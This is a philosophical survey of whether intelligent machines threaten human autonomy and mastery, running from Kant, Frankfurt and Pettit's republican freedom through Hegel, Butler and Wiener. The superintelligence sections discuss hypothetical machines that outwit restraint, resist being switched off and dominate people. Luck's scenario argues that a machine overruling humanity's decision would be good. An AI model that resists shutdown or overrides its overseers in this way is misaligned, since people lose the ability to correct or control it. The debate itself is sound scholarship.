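# Whether intelligent machines threaten human autonomy and mastery

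## What autonomy and mastery mean, and four ways machines might threaten them

Whether intelligent machines threaten human autonomy and mastery is a question in moral and political philosophy, the philosophy of technology and religious ethics. Autonomy means governing one's own life by reasons and values that one endorses on reflection. Mastery means having effective command over something, such as a tool, a servant, nature or oneself. Some people who think machines endanger autonomy or mastery expect machines to take power, others expect people to grow weak from being served, and others fear the people who own the machines.

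The same confusion appears in public policy. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, showed that guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) protect quite different things under the name of autonomy. An expert group advising the European Commission put respect for autonomy first among its four ethical principles and took it to rule out unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation. The OECD refers instead to a capacity for human determination, and other bodies want people to keep the power to make decisions. A rule against manipulating voters online serves a different aim from a rule that lets passengers overrule a driverless car.

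### Three accounts of autonomy

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that the will is autonomous when it is a law to itself. A person acts on maxims, which are rules she adopts for herself, and a maxim can count as a moral law only if every rational being could will it too. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains, Kant called it heteronomy to take one's principles from political leaders, pastors or society, and he counted a person's own inclinations as outside forces too. A trader who tells the truth because lying would damage his reputation is therefore heteronomous. He would be autonomous if he told the truth even when a lie could never hurt him, because he could not will lying as a rule for everyone.

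Most recent writers use "autonomy" in a less demanding sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) separates Kant's moral autonomy from personal autonomy, which people can show in any part of life, whether or not it involves morality. An addicted smoker, for example, may govern her life as a whole but fail to govern her smoking. Personal autonomy also has a basic form, which nearly all adults have and which protects them from paternalism, and an ideal form, which perhaps nobody reaches. A claim that machines reduce autonomy may therefore apply to only one part of a person's life, or only to the ideal form.

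In the 1970s, the American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin shaped the discussion of personal autonomy with an account based on desires about desires. Course notes from Pomona College set out the definitions in Frankfurt's 1971 paper. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act, and a second-order volition is her wish that a particular desire be her will. Frankfurt illustrated these definitions with three addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want the craving to move him to act, and when it does, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict has the craving but no view on whether it should move him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving, and Frankfurt held that he takes the drug freely, even though he would have the craving whatever he thought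 of it. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out, and later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy. Dworkin made the connection himself in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), where he held that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and has come to do so in a way that meets certain procedural conditions.

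Critics objected that this account leads to a regress. If a desire is a person's own only because of a higher desire, the higher one seems to need another above it, and so on without end. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt answered that the series stops where a person commits herself without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. Manipulation is a harder problem. If a hypnotist planted both a desire and the second-order volition that supports it, the subject would still pass Frankfurt's test. John Christman therefore made a desire's history part of the test. Dworkin later stopped requiring that a person identify with a desire, but still required the capacity to ask whether she does. Anyone who fears that a recommendation system shapes both its users' tastes and their opinion of those tastes needs a revision of this kind, because Frankfurt's original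 account would still count those users as autonomous.

Feminist philosophers had a different complaint. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's *Relational Autonomy* (2000) sorts feminist criticisms of the Kantian picture into five kinds, all of which reject the idea of an isolated self that needs nobody. A common test case, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and counts whatever interests she forms as less important than his. She appears to have no second thoughts, so Frankfurt's account seems to count her as autonomous, a result many feminist philosophers reject.

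Relational theorists differ over what has gone wrong in such a life. On causal accounts, relationships develop or impair the capacity for autonomy. On constitutive accounts, social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, for example, holds that autonomy requires de facto power over the choices that direct one's life, so a slave lacks it whatever he thinks of his condition. The problem with this view is that outsiders may overrule a person's own judgment of her life. Uma Narayan wrote about women in an Indian Muslim community who live in seclusion and can name both its benefits and its drawbacks, and she warned against treating them as dupes.

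The same disagreement applies to machines. Suppose a machine arranges a woman's life well and could overrule her on anything important, and she wholeheartedly approves of this. She is autonomous on Frankfurt's account but not on Oshana's. Learning more about the machine would not settle which account is right.

Prunkl splits autonomy into two dimensions, authenticity and agency, which AI can affect separately. Authenticity concerns whether a person's beliefs, values and motives are her own or the product of manipulation and distortion. Agency is her ability to act on them. More generally, agency means the capacity to form intentions, act on them and affect what happens, and Prunkl adds that the person must have meaningful options. A social-media feed that exploits its users' weaknesses damages authenticity. A feed that narrows people's choices until they come to prefer what is on offer may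 also damage it. Agency suffers when a biased algorithm keeps patients from health care, when surveillance restricts liberty, or when people hand over so many decisions that they lose the competence to make them. Following Christman, Prunkl argues that researchers studying authenticity must find out whether users stand by their decisions after a chance to reflect, and not just observe what they do.

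### Mastery over tools, servants, nature and oneself

Philosophers wrote about self-mastery long before they wrote about autonomy. Plato pictured the soul as a human being, a lion and a many-headed beast, and called the soul just when the human part, reason, governs. The twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin still used the language of mastery when he described positive liberty as the individual's wish to be his own master. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) takes Berlin as its starting point.

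What it takes to command something outside oneself depends on what is being commanded. A carpenter commands a chisel if she has the skill and the chisel is sharp. A servant has to understand an order and use discretion in carrying it out, so command over a servant also takes obedience and some way of checking on it. Command over nature means getting rivers, soils and diseases to behave as people wish, and rests largely on knowledge.

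A person can lose any one of these and keep the others. A photographer whose camera overrides her settings has lost command of a tool, but her assistant still follows instructions and she still controls her temper. A landowner may lose command of a steward, who runs the farms as he pleases, while the ploughs still work, the fields yield and the owner drinks in moderation. A farmer with good machinery, reliable workers and self-control has no command over the rain in a drought. An engineer who has dammed a river and directs a thousand people may be unable to stop gambling.

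AI resembles both a tool and a servant, since people buy it as they buy a tool but instruct it in words, as they would a servant. They can therefore lose command of it because they do not understand how it works, or because it carries out an instruction in a way nobody wanted. Gaining one sort of mastery may also mean losing some of another. For example, software may help a hospital control disease better, while the hospital's doctors control the software less well than they controlled their old instruments.

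### Control and knowledge

People usually answer for what they command, which is one reason mastery matters morally. Philosophers commonly set two conditions for holding someone responsible for an act, and both go back to Aristotle. The person must have had control over the act, and she must have known, or been in a position to know, what she was doing. A nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle controls her hand but doesn't know what she is injecting. When a driver's brakes fail, he knows what is about to happen but can't stop the car.

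Neither condition has a precise boundary. Frankfurt denied that control requires the ability to do otherwise. He held that someone who acted on the will he wanted to have is responsible even if he had no alternative. Ignorance excuses less when a person could easily have found out. Machines can make both conditions harder to meet, because they may act too fast for anyone to intervene and on grounds that nobody can inspect.

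### Four threats

Machines might come to rule people. The machine usually imagined in this role is a superintelligence, which greatly exceeds human thinking in almost every field. Such a ruler could be kind and still dominate people under Philip Pettit's definition of domination, which is the capacity to interfere in another's choices at will and with impunity, whether or not anyone uses it. The argument depends on the machine having aims of its own, or something that functions like them, and on people being unable to take their power back.

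Obedient machines might weaken the people they serve. An owner who hands over one task after another stops practising, and may eventually be unable to do the work or judge it. Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine now exercises it instead. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) propose a model in which people transfer their autonomy in small steps without noticing, while keeping their formal authority. In this model, people can relearn what they have lost, but not quickly enough in an emergency. The model is theoretical, and Margondai and colleagues describe the evidence behind it as "convergent rather than conclusive".

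A technical system might keep running without anyone controlling it as a whole. For example, a hospital may buy software because neighbouring hospitals have it. Insurers then adjust their terms to the software, medical schools teach it, and after some years no one can do without it, though no one chose that outcome. This can happen even if the machines have no aims and aren't very intelligent, and even if the people involved are all competent and each controls a part of the system.

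Finally, some people might rule others through machines. Hamilton argues that the companies behind social media and online advertising already do. In one of his examples, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because advertisements might otherwise follow him from device to device and spoil the surprise. He has changed what he does even though nobody has interfered with him. Sparks and Jayaram, whom Hamilton discusses, argue that an algorithm cannot dominate anyone because it has no will, and they think that government by algorithm might spare citizens the moods and pride of officials. But they concede that a bank's lending algorithm may merely pass on the will of its creators unless customers can challenge its decisions. So even if their argument is sound, the bank may still dominate its customers through the algorithm.

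Perfect obedience in machines would remove the danger that machines rule. It would do nothing for people who have grown weak by relying on machines that serve them well. It would also worsen the danger that a few people rule through machines, because human soldiers and clerks sometimes refuse a tyrant's orders, and perfectly obedient machines would not. The threats can also worsen one another, since people who no longer know how to run a power grid would struggle to take it back from a machine or a company.

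### A physician and a ranking

Suppose a physician runs an intensive-care unit that has fewer beds than patients who need them, and a computer system ranks the patients for the next free bed. She has the authority to change the order but almost always accepts it. If more patients survive than when she ranked them unaided, what has she lost?

The physician may lose nothing by relying on the ranking. People often delegate, which means handing over a task or decision while keeping, at least in name, the right to take it back. In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, Prunkl imagines Sarah, who is busy and asks her friend John to choose her groceries. Sarah has hardly given up her autonomy, since she asked voluntarily and knew what she was asking for. If she had no time to shop and no choice but to ask, she would depend on John. But everyone depends on other people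 and on things like electricity, and Prunkl thinks we should ask whether a given dependence is legitimate. It also does not matter in itself that a machine works without supervision. The ranking might even bring the physician's decisions closer to her own values by correcting biases she would disown.

A person who follows someone else's advice still acts on her own judgment that she should follow it. But her authority may be a formality, like that of a president who signs laws the army has dictated to him, a comparison from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002). We can't tell from how often the physician agrees with the rankings which case is hers, because a doctor who checks every ranking and finds it sound will agree about as often as one who signs without reading. But the doctor who checks would probably reject a bad ranking, while the other would sign it.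 On one family of theories, this responsiveness to reasons is what makes an agent autonomous.

Some philosophers would say that the question hardly matters, because they prefer orthonomy, or right rule, to self-rule. If the right patients get the beds, it is not obvious why anyone should care who decides. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* concedes part of this challenge. It keeps autonomy as an ideal but makes self-governance depend on the capacity to govern well. That capacity seems the right thing to focus on in the physician's case. She most needs to keep the ability to tell a good ranking from a bad one, because the patients, the treatments and the software will all change, and somebody has to notice when last year's good ranking is no longer good. If others in the hospital can do that reliably, her own loss is smaller.

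The physician can also rely on a system with a good survival rate without examining the values behind its ranking. Any such system has to weigh the chance of survival against, say, urgency or the years of life a patient could expect, and someone other than the physician has probably set the weights. If she has never learned what they are, she cannot endorse them on reflection. She may govern the rest of her life as firmly as ever, but Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez are concerned specifically with human agency within specialized domains of action. Her responsibility is also doubtful because, although she has control, at least formally, she may not know why the patient in fourth place is ranked there, and a good average would not help her explain it to that patient's family.

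## Would a benevolent superintelligence still be a master?

The physician can refuse a ranking she thinks is wrong, but people who lived alongside a superintelligence might not be able to refuse it anything, even if it treated them well and seldom interfered with them. Whether they would still be free depends on what political freedom is, and the two best-known accounts of it imply different answers.

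### Freedom and the kindly slave-owner

On the account that Isaiah Berlin made famous, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Neo-republicans such as the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit take their idea of freedom from ancient Rome and define it as the absence of domination. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that another person is in a position to make.

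As Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination*, someone interferes with a choice if she removes an option, penalizes it, misleads the chooser about it, or credibly threatens to do any of these things. A power is arbitrary if it is unchecked, even when its holder uses it predictably and well. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and moving around.

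The standard example is a slave-owner who means well and leaves his slaves alone. If freedom is non-interference, these slaves have a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out a stranger implication of this definition, that a slave who learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side becomes freer every year because he suffers less interference. Neo-republicans deny that he is becoming freer, because the master could start whipping him tomorrow. Berlin compared a free person's options to open doors. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them.

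People can also accept interference without losing their freedom. Suppose Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice. If she begs for it that evening and he refuses, he interferes with her choice but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. A machine might restrict people a great deal without becoming their master, as long as those people controlled the restrictions.

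Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer suspect that non-domination is only an obscure name for security against interference. Neo-republicans reply that an exceptionally kind master can make his slaves very secure and still be their master, so the aim should be to reduce his power over them rather than to make him kinder. Much of the argument about superintelligence depends on this dispute. Anyone who thinks freedom requires only a reliable guarantee against interference has no freedom-based reason to object to a reliably kind machine.

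### Sparrow's argument

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that once computers got control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Many who take this prospect seriously have concluded that researchers must find a way to make superintelligent machines friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replied that even complete success would leave people enslaved.

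His argument begins with the claim that people should want to be free. If freedom is the absence of domination, they should not want anything to dominate them. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them, even if it never uses that power. A superintelligence could interfere this way because it could outwit any attempt to restrain it. Making it friendly would change its aims but not its power to interfere. So people should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist.

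The premise that a superintelligence could outwit people comes from writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Sparrow calls it an article of faith among them. He grants it for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that superintelligence may arrive fairly soon, though he admits that he struggles to judge how likely that is. He therefore concludes only that, if the risk is real, a concern for freedom gives people a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

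A friendly machine might interfere only when this was in people's interests. Sparrow compares such a machine to a benevolent dictator, who is still a dictator. Pettit's early work seems to allow for such a machine, since he wrote that interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of those affected, as they judge them. But a friendly machine would track people's interests by choice, and nothing would force it to continue.

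A more modest machine might ask people what they wanted, listen to their debates and then carry out their decisions. Sparrow thinks "there is something in this", since people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But he says that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and if it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it, ultimately by overthrowing it. As Simpson (2017) explains in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Pettit also thinks that citizens control a state through their readiness to resist it, by voting, protest, civil disobedience and, in the last resort, revolution. A superintelligence could hold hearings and publish its reasons, but if people remained unconvinced and it went ahead anyway, they would have no way to stop it.

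The most promising proposal is a machine that cannot want to harm people. Sparrow distinguishes this from a machine that could want to but never will. The second kind could harm people if it ever wanted to, so they remain at its mercy even if that desire is certain never to arise. He accepts that a machine designed to be incapable of the desire would preserve human freedom, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also wonders whether a machine limited in this way would be an agent at all, and he fears that its fixed idea of people's interests might differ from their own.

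Pettit's theory gives this proposal some support. On his view, a powerful person's moral convictions do not end domination, because she might abandon them or act against them. But according to Simpson, Pettit allows that an internal block does end it if the block disables her in the way a phobia does. A machine that could not even consider harming people would be more like someone with a phobia than like a kindly master. Sparrow's doubt about agency is not very strong either, since most people could not bring themselves to want to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them being agents.

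His worry about fixed interests is harder to answer. A block against killing people would still let the machine interfere in everything else they do. A block that protected all their interests would require somebody to specify those interests in advance, and the machine would keep following that specification even if people later changed their minds. Andrea can give Bob new instructions about the key, but people could do the same with a machine only if they kept some of the control that the block was supposed to replace.

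### Looking the machine in the eye

By Pettit's rough test, people are free in relation to one another if they can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere. Sparrow argues that people could not pass this test with a superintelligence. They would have an incentive to please it, as dogs and cats please the people who feed them, and would find it hard to plan while wondering how it might respond.

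Sparrow takes the test to show whether people feel dominated, and assumes their feelings are usually accurate. That assumption is risky here, since a superintelligence might be very good at putting people at ease. Pettit asks instead whether people have good reason for fear or deference. A timid person may fear someone with no power over her, and a defiant slave may fear nobody. A contented population could therefore fail Pettit's version of the test without noticing anything wrong.

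Simpson argues that republican freedom is impossible, because citizens strong enough to resist their government could also band together against any one of their number. He imagines a Dalit, a member of a caste once treated as untouchable, drawing water from a village well. In the past the villagers might have lynched him for it, but they have all come to reject caste, and he no longer thinks about the danger. Only their convictions protect him, and on Pettit's theory that is not enough to make him free. If Simpson is right, no one who lives among other people has republican freedom, so a superintelligence could not take it away.

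Pettit replies by distinguishing what an existing agent can do from the possibility that a dangerous agent will come into being. Villagers who have no common plan, and do not know that the others would back them, cannot attack at will. They might one day become a group that can, but that is only a possibility of domination. In Pettit's contrasting example, a café is full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the rest would support him if he told a newcomer to leave, so they dominate the newcomer even if nobody speaks.

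This reply works for the man at the well, but it would not help people who lived with a superintelligence, because the machine would not need to find allies or form a common plan and would presumably know its own strength. The same distinction limits what Sparrow's argument can show about the present. While no superintelligence exists, people face a possibility of domination, and Pettit thinks they should worry about it in proportion to its probability.

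### Luck's reply

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said that he would like people to be the family pet and have somebody take care of them. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, asks whether that would be so bad. He replaces the machine in Sparrow's argument with God. In this version, people should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. God could interfere in their choices, and they would have no control over this, so they should not want God to exist.

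Luck borrows Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Sparrow's replies seem to work as well against this God as against the machine. A God who interferes only for people's good is still like the benevolent dictator, people cannot overthrow even a God who consults them first, and nobody can look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone who hopes that God exists, whether or not she believes it, must reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck suggests rejecting the premise that people should want to be free, at least without qualification.

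He supports this with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humanity transform itself, and people slowly become decadent and fearful. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilization that has a superintelligence or might soon build one. In one future the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the other it can, and it stops the attack. The machine that intervenes dominates humanity, but Luck thinks its future is plainly better. He argues that people should want what he calls optimal freedom, the most freedom they can have while something stands ready to interfere when, and only when, interference is right.

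Luck's example doesn't show that the intervention must be justified by a higher value than freedom from domination, because protecting the aliens from human domination could justify it. Neo-republicans already accept that a state may restrain criminals to protect their victims, but they insist that the public control the state, and nobody controls Luck's machine. We approve of what the machine does because Luck tells us that it acts rightly. The people in his story aren't told this, and they would see a machine overruling them whether its judgment was right or wrong.

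Luck also uses the example of parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that raising children without any arbitrary power over them would mean giving up things that matter more, such as adequate care and intimacy. She says parents should still choose the least dominating arrangement available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers an older version of this point by saying that a relationship can be valuable as a whole without every part of it being valuable. Parents' arbitrary power can therefore be unavoidable without being good in itself. Children's rights reduced that power and made family life better.

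Children also grow up, and parents hold power over them partly to raise adults who can do without it. A superintelligence's power over people would have no such natural end, and might even grow as the machine improved itself. Courts can remove a child from abusive parents, but there would be no court above a superintelligence. Luck concedes that a child's limited understanding may justify domination that would be wrong over an adult, and he declines to argue that humanity is too immature to govern itself. Without that argument, Gheaus's case shows that domination is sometimes permissible, but not that adults should accept it from a machine.

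The comparison with God depends on what God is like. Luck admits that the God of the Book of Job looks like an arbitrary power, since Job had no control over the deaths of his children, and he turns to Swinburne's God partly to avoid this. Believers disagree over whether God's power is arbitrary, since some hold that his goodness or promises bind him and others that whatever he wills is right because he wills it. Even a God who could not do wrong might do things that people did not want and could not prevent, so Luck can still call the relationship domination. But a believer may answer that such a God is safe to live under because goodness belongs to his nature. Engineers would have to build goodness into a machine, and then check their work on something far cleverer than they are. People can also decide whether to build the machine, a choice they don't have about God's existence.

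Luck says he is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator. He and Sparrow disagree less than their titles suggest, since both think the machine would be a master. Sparrow even accepts that people should agree to become its pets in some circumstances. They disagree about how much the loss of freedom matters compared with what a good master could provide. Pettit's definition of freedom cannot resolve this disagreement because it does not establish how much freedom is worth.

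### Masters without minds

Sparks and Jayaram claim that an algorithm cannot dominate anyone because it has no will. This would defeat Sparrow's argument if it applied to a superintelligence, but it probably does not on Pettit's undemanding account of agency. For Pettit, a system is an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. He counts states and companies as agents, and also teams that have ready-made plans for only a few situations, such as lifeguards on a beach. He says the lifeguards would dominate the bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

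Pettit writes about people and groups, not machines, but a computer system that pursued goals and adjusted its plans to circumstances would seem to meet his description, whether or not it was conscious. He also holds that a dominator must be aware of its power. A machine could meet this condition if awareness means only representing what it can do and acting accordingly. If awareness requires experience, an unconscious machine could not dominate anyone, and living under it would be more like living beside a volcano, though people would still have lost their options.

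Niko Kolodny, a philosopher whom Pettit criticises, thinks the more basic complaint is against inferiority, or being set beneath another person in a hierarchy. He restricts it to relations between natural persons, and considers it a kind of category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body. If the same goes for machines, nobody could be a superintelligence's inferior in Kolodny's sense. Sparrow's talk of pets would then be somewhat less persuasive, because part of what people dislike about being a pet is the low rank. Sparrow's argument depends on Pettit's view that people who live under a master complain above all of being vulnerable to the master's power.

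Hamilton says that simpler algorithms dominate people, as do the companies behind them. He describes a teenager who changes how she behaves towards her friends to rise in Snapchat's ranking of friendships, and he compares her to academics who adapt their research to a journal's Impact Factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite it. But an Impact Factor has no goals and cannot decide to interfere with anyone. Farmers also adapt to the weather without being dominated by it. Pettit's idea of structural domination fits such cases better. On this account, rules, norms and other impersonal arrangements can leave some people exposed to the power of others, who are the ones that dominate them.

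Hamilton's case is stronger when he turns to the companies, whose power over people doesn't require a machine with a will. Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and OpenAI ended the attempt by blocking his access. Voters had no say in that decision, though many people might welcome it. Hamilton also argues that being able to leave doesn't make users free. Avoiding Google's data collection would mean almost entirely disconnecting from the internet, and someone who deleted her social-media accounts would still live under politicians whose election the platforms had influenced.

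### Machines that people can still overrule

Sparrow's argument concerns a machine that nobody can stop. It has little bearing on a machine that people can switch off or whose decisions they can successfully challenge, so it doesn't show that people should refuse every capable machine. Domination comes in degrees, and a machine that people could overrule only slowly or at great expense would fall somewhere between a tool and a master.

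*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares a governing superintelligence with an independent central bank. Voters cannot reverse a central bank's decisions from day to day, but legislators can change its mandate, and occasionally do. People dominated by an ordinary institution can restrict its mandate, replace its officials or reorganise its oversight. If the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, there may be nothing to reform. Pettit assumed in his theory that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A citizen who suspects a central bank of error can hire an economist to check its reasoning, but people governed by a superintelligence might keep a legal right of appeal and be unable to tell when to use it.

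It also matters who can turn the machine off. If only the company that built it could, the machine would not be the company's master, but everyone else would depend on the company's goodwill. Pettit wants citizens to have an equal share in controlling the state, and by that standard it would not be enough for one company to control the off switch. Hamilton suggests that recommendation systems should explain their suggestions and let users override them easily, and that international institutions should hold the companies to account. These measures can work only if somebody can make the companies, and through them the machines, obey.

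A machine that people can switch off today might later become able to stop them. On Pettit's theory, it would not dominate them until then, although they would have more reason to worry as the change became more likely. Pettit holds that people can be dominated without knowing it, and if the machine went on behaving well, they might find out only when they tried to switch it off.

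## Does being served by machines weaken the master?

People imagined machines that would serve them long before anyone feared that machines might rule. In *Politics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle counted a servant as an instrument, like a ship's rudder except that the servant is alive. He then imagined tools that could do their own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", like the legendary statues of Daedalus and the self-moving tripods of the god Hephaestus. If a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre without a hand to guide them, he wrote, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves.

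Aristotle made the remark to explain what slaves are for, not as a recommendation. Shortly afterward, he argued that some people are slaves by nature. He thought the master's knowledge was nothing great, because a master only has to know how to order what the slave must know how to do. Masters who could afford it left even the ordering to a steward and spent their time on philosophy or politics.

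If Aristotle was right, people could leave all the work to machines, keep giving the orders and lose nothing. Most of the later arguments that being served weakens the master deny that giving orders can be separated so easily from doing the work.

### Hegel's master and servant

The classic argument that mastery defeats itself comes from G. W. F. Hegel's *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807). Hegel was writing about relations between conscious beings. He started from the claim that a person can be fully aware of herself as free only if another free being acknowledges her as free, which he called recognition. She may feel certain of her independence, but this remains a private conviction until someone she regards as independent confirms it.

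Hegel imagined two such people meeting, each sure of himself but not of the other. To prove that he is more than an animal attached to its own survival, each risks his life and tries to kill the other. A dead man cannot recognise anyone, so the fight can produce recognition only if both survive and one gives in because he cannot bear to die. The one who gives in becomes the servant, or bondsman, and the other becomes the master.

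The master has won a servant who both acknowledges him and works for him. The servant deals with the resistance of things, for example by ploughing a field, so the master only has to enjoy the result. But the master wanted an independent person to confirm his own independence. He has made that person dependent, and the servant's acknowledgement is worth very little because he dares not withhold it.

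Meanwhile the servant changes. During the fight he feared for his whole existence, and Hegel thought that this terror shook loose everything fixed in him. Service then teaches him to put off his desires, and Hegel described labour as "desire restrained and checked". The master's satisfaction disappears with the things he consumes, but the servant shapes things that last. The servant sees his own thinking in the object he has made, and he discovers that he has a mind of his own through work that had seemed to carry out only someone else's ideas. Hegel insisted that the terror and the work are both necessary. Without the terror, he thought, the servant would have only stubbornness and a limited cleverness.

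In this passage, Hegel's master depends on the servant for his idea of who he is, and his enjoyment produces nothing lasting. The servant doesn't overthrow him, and he doesn't forget how to feed himself, though readers sometimes take Hegel to mean one or the other. Hegel also offered no evidence that someone who only encounters finished things never learns the skill of making them, though that is a natural claim to add.

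### The tragedy of the master

In *The tragedy of the master*, Coeckelbergh (2015) used Hegel's passage to argue that the main problem with automation is that people remain masters, rather than that they might become slaves, as the usual warning about robots has it. He argued that, as masters, they risk becoming vulnerable, alienated and automated.

Masters served by machines are vulnerable because they depend on those machines. They are alienated because the machines stand between them and nature, as the servant stood between Hegel's master and the field. Their own lives may also become automated, as when a call-centre manager spends the day pressing whichever key her screen prompts.

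Somebody still has to keep the machines running, which could count as work for these masters. Coeckelbergh argues that supervising a machine isn't work if work means mixing one's labour with nature, but that repairing it is. Repair also brings know-how that supervision does not. He acknowledges that much depends on how far people delegate. A surgeon who operates through a robot still does much of the operation herself, although she relies heavily on the equipment and may feel distant from her patient.

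His definition of work is too narrow to show that supervisors grow weak. Like a supervisor, a judge does not mix her labour with nature, but her job doesn't leave her without skill or a mind of her own, because she has to reason about hard cases and live with the results. Supervising a machine would weaken people only if it gave them too little to reason about, and some kinds of supervision give them plenty.

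Coeckelbergh doubts that people should discuss technology in terms of masters and slaves, and he objects to the assumptions about people and machines behind this language. But he thinks the language draws attention to relations among people, especially to power and unemployment. Aristotle wrote that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would no longer need slaves, but he didn't say what would become of the weavers. The owners of an automated mill are unlikely to be the people who used to work in it, so a theory about what happens to "the master" leaves out the former workers.

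### Butler's small steps

Samuel Butler suggested in *Darwin Among the Machines* that machines might gradually turn from servants into masters. Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, published the piece in 1863 as a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, alongside plants and animals. Usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals, because people kept and improved whichever machines served them best.

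Machines gain power over people by serving them well. The more useful machines are, the more of their lives people spend fuelling, repairing and improving them, and Butler thought that people were becoming more subservient in this way every day. He expected people to end up living comfortably under machines, much as dogs and horses live under people. He thought the machines would treat people kindly because they would need them for maintenance and for building new machines. He even supposed that people would probably be better off tame than wild.

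People can come to depend on machines without anyone making a bad choice. A farmer who buys a steam pump is better off with it, and so is his son, who buys a second pump and digs no wells. If the grandson cannot farm at all without pumps, it is hard to say who should have refused them. Margondai and colleagues' model follows the same pattern within one person's working life.

Butler proposed that people should destroy every machine at once, and he took any reply that this was impossible as proof that their servitude had already begun. This test is too broad, because it would also make people slaves to wheat, since they could not give up farming either. People depend on steam engines as they depend on wheat, and neither dominates them.

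Butler presented both sides in *Erewhon* (1872), his novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. One philosopher argues that the servant becomes the master by degrees too small to notice. Another replies that machines are extra limbs that people happen to keep outside their bodies. Butler later recalled that he had based part of the discussion on a second newspaper article, which treated machines from a different point of view. He also regretted that some reviewers had read these chapters as an attack on Darwin.

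If a machine is like a limb, a better machine makes its owner stronger, and it makes no sense to describe the relationship as servitude. This comparison fits a spade, but it is less convincing for a machine that makes choices on its owner's behalf, because limbs don't make choices.

### Clever servants

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought Butler's warning had become more serious by 1960 because Butler's machines supplied only power, while the newer ones also did some thinking. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes programs that learned to play draughts from the record of their own games. After ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, they could beat the person who had programmed them.

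Wiener argued that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel. An owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to be useful but also obedient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that in ancient times a clever Greek philosopher must often have dominated the actions of the less intelligent Roman who owned him.

In Pettit's sense, the Roman dominated his Greek slave, since he could have him whipped or sold. But the Roman had lost effective command, because his decisions depended on what the Greek chose to tell him. Unlike the Greek, though, a machine might have no purposes of its own. It seems possible for a servant to be brilliant at finding means and never question the ends it is given. If so, intelligence and obedience are compatible, and Wiener's comparison fails.

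His other examples are stronger, because the servants in them have no purposes of their own. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, it may bankrupt him by making bottles nobody will buy before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because it doesn't stop. The factory and the broom do exactly what their masters told them to do, but the masters had not said what they really wanted and found this out too late.

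Wiener compared people in this position to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles may be sound, but he gets no signal from them about where his legs are, so he cannot stand up. An owner may likewise have a working off switch and not know that he needs to use it. This is also an answer to Butler's second philosopher, since even a real limb is useless to someone who gets no information from it. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines has to develop as fast as the machines' performance, because otherwise they will criticize the machines only after the damage is done.

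So the conflict between intelligence and subservience is practical. An owner gives a clever servant discretion to save himself trouble. But the more discretion he gives, the less his instructions determine what will happen, and the more he has to understand to stay in command, which is the trouble he was trying to avoid.

### Taking over when out of practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how the same thing happens to a person whose job is to watch a machine. The paper is mainly about industrial plants that run themselves most of the time, with a human operator standing by in case something goes wrong.

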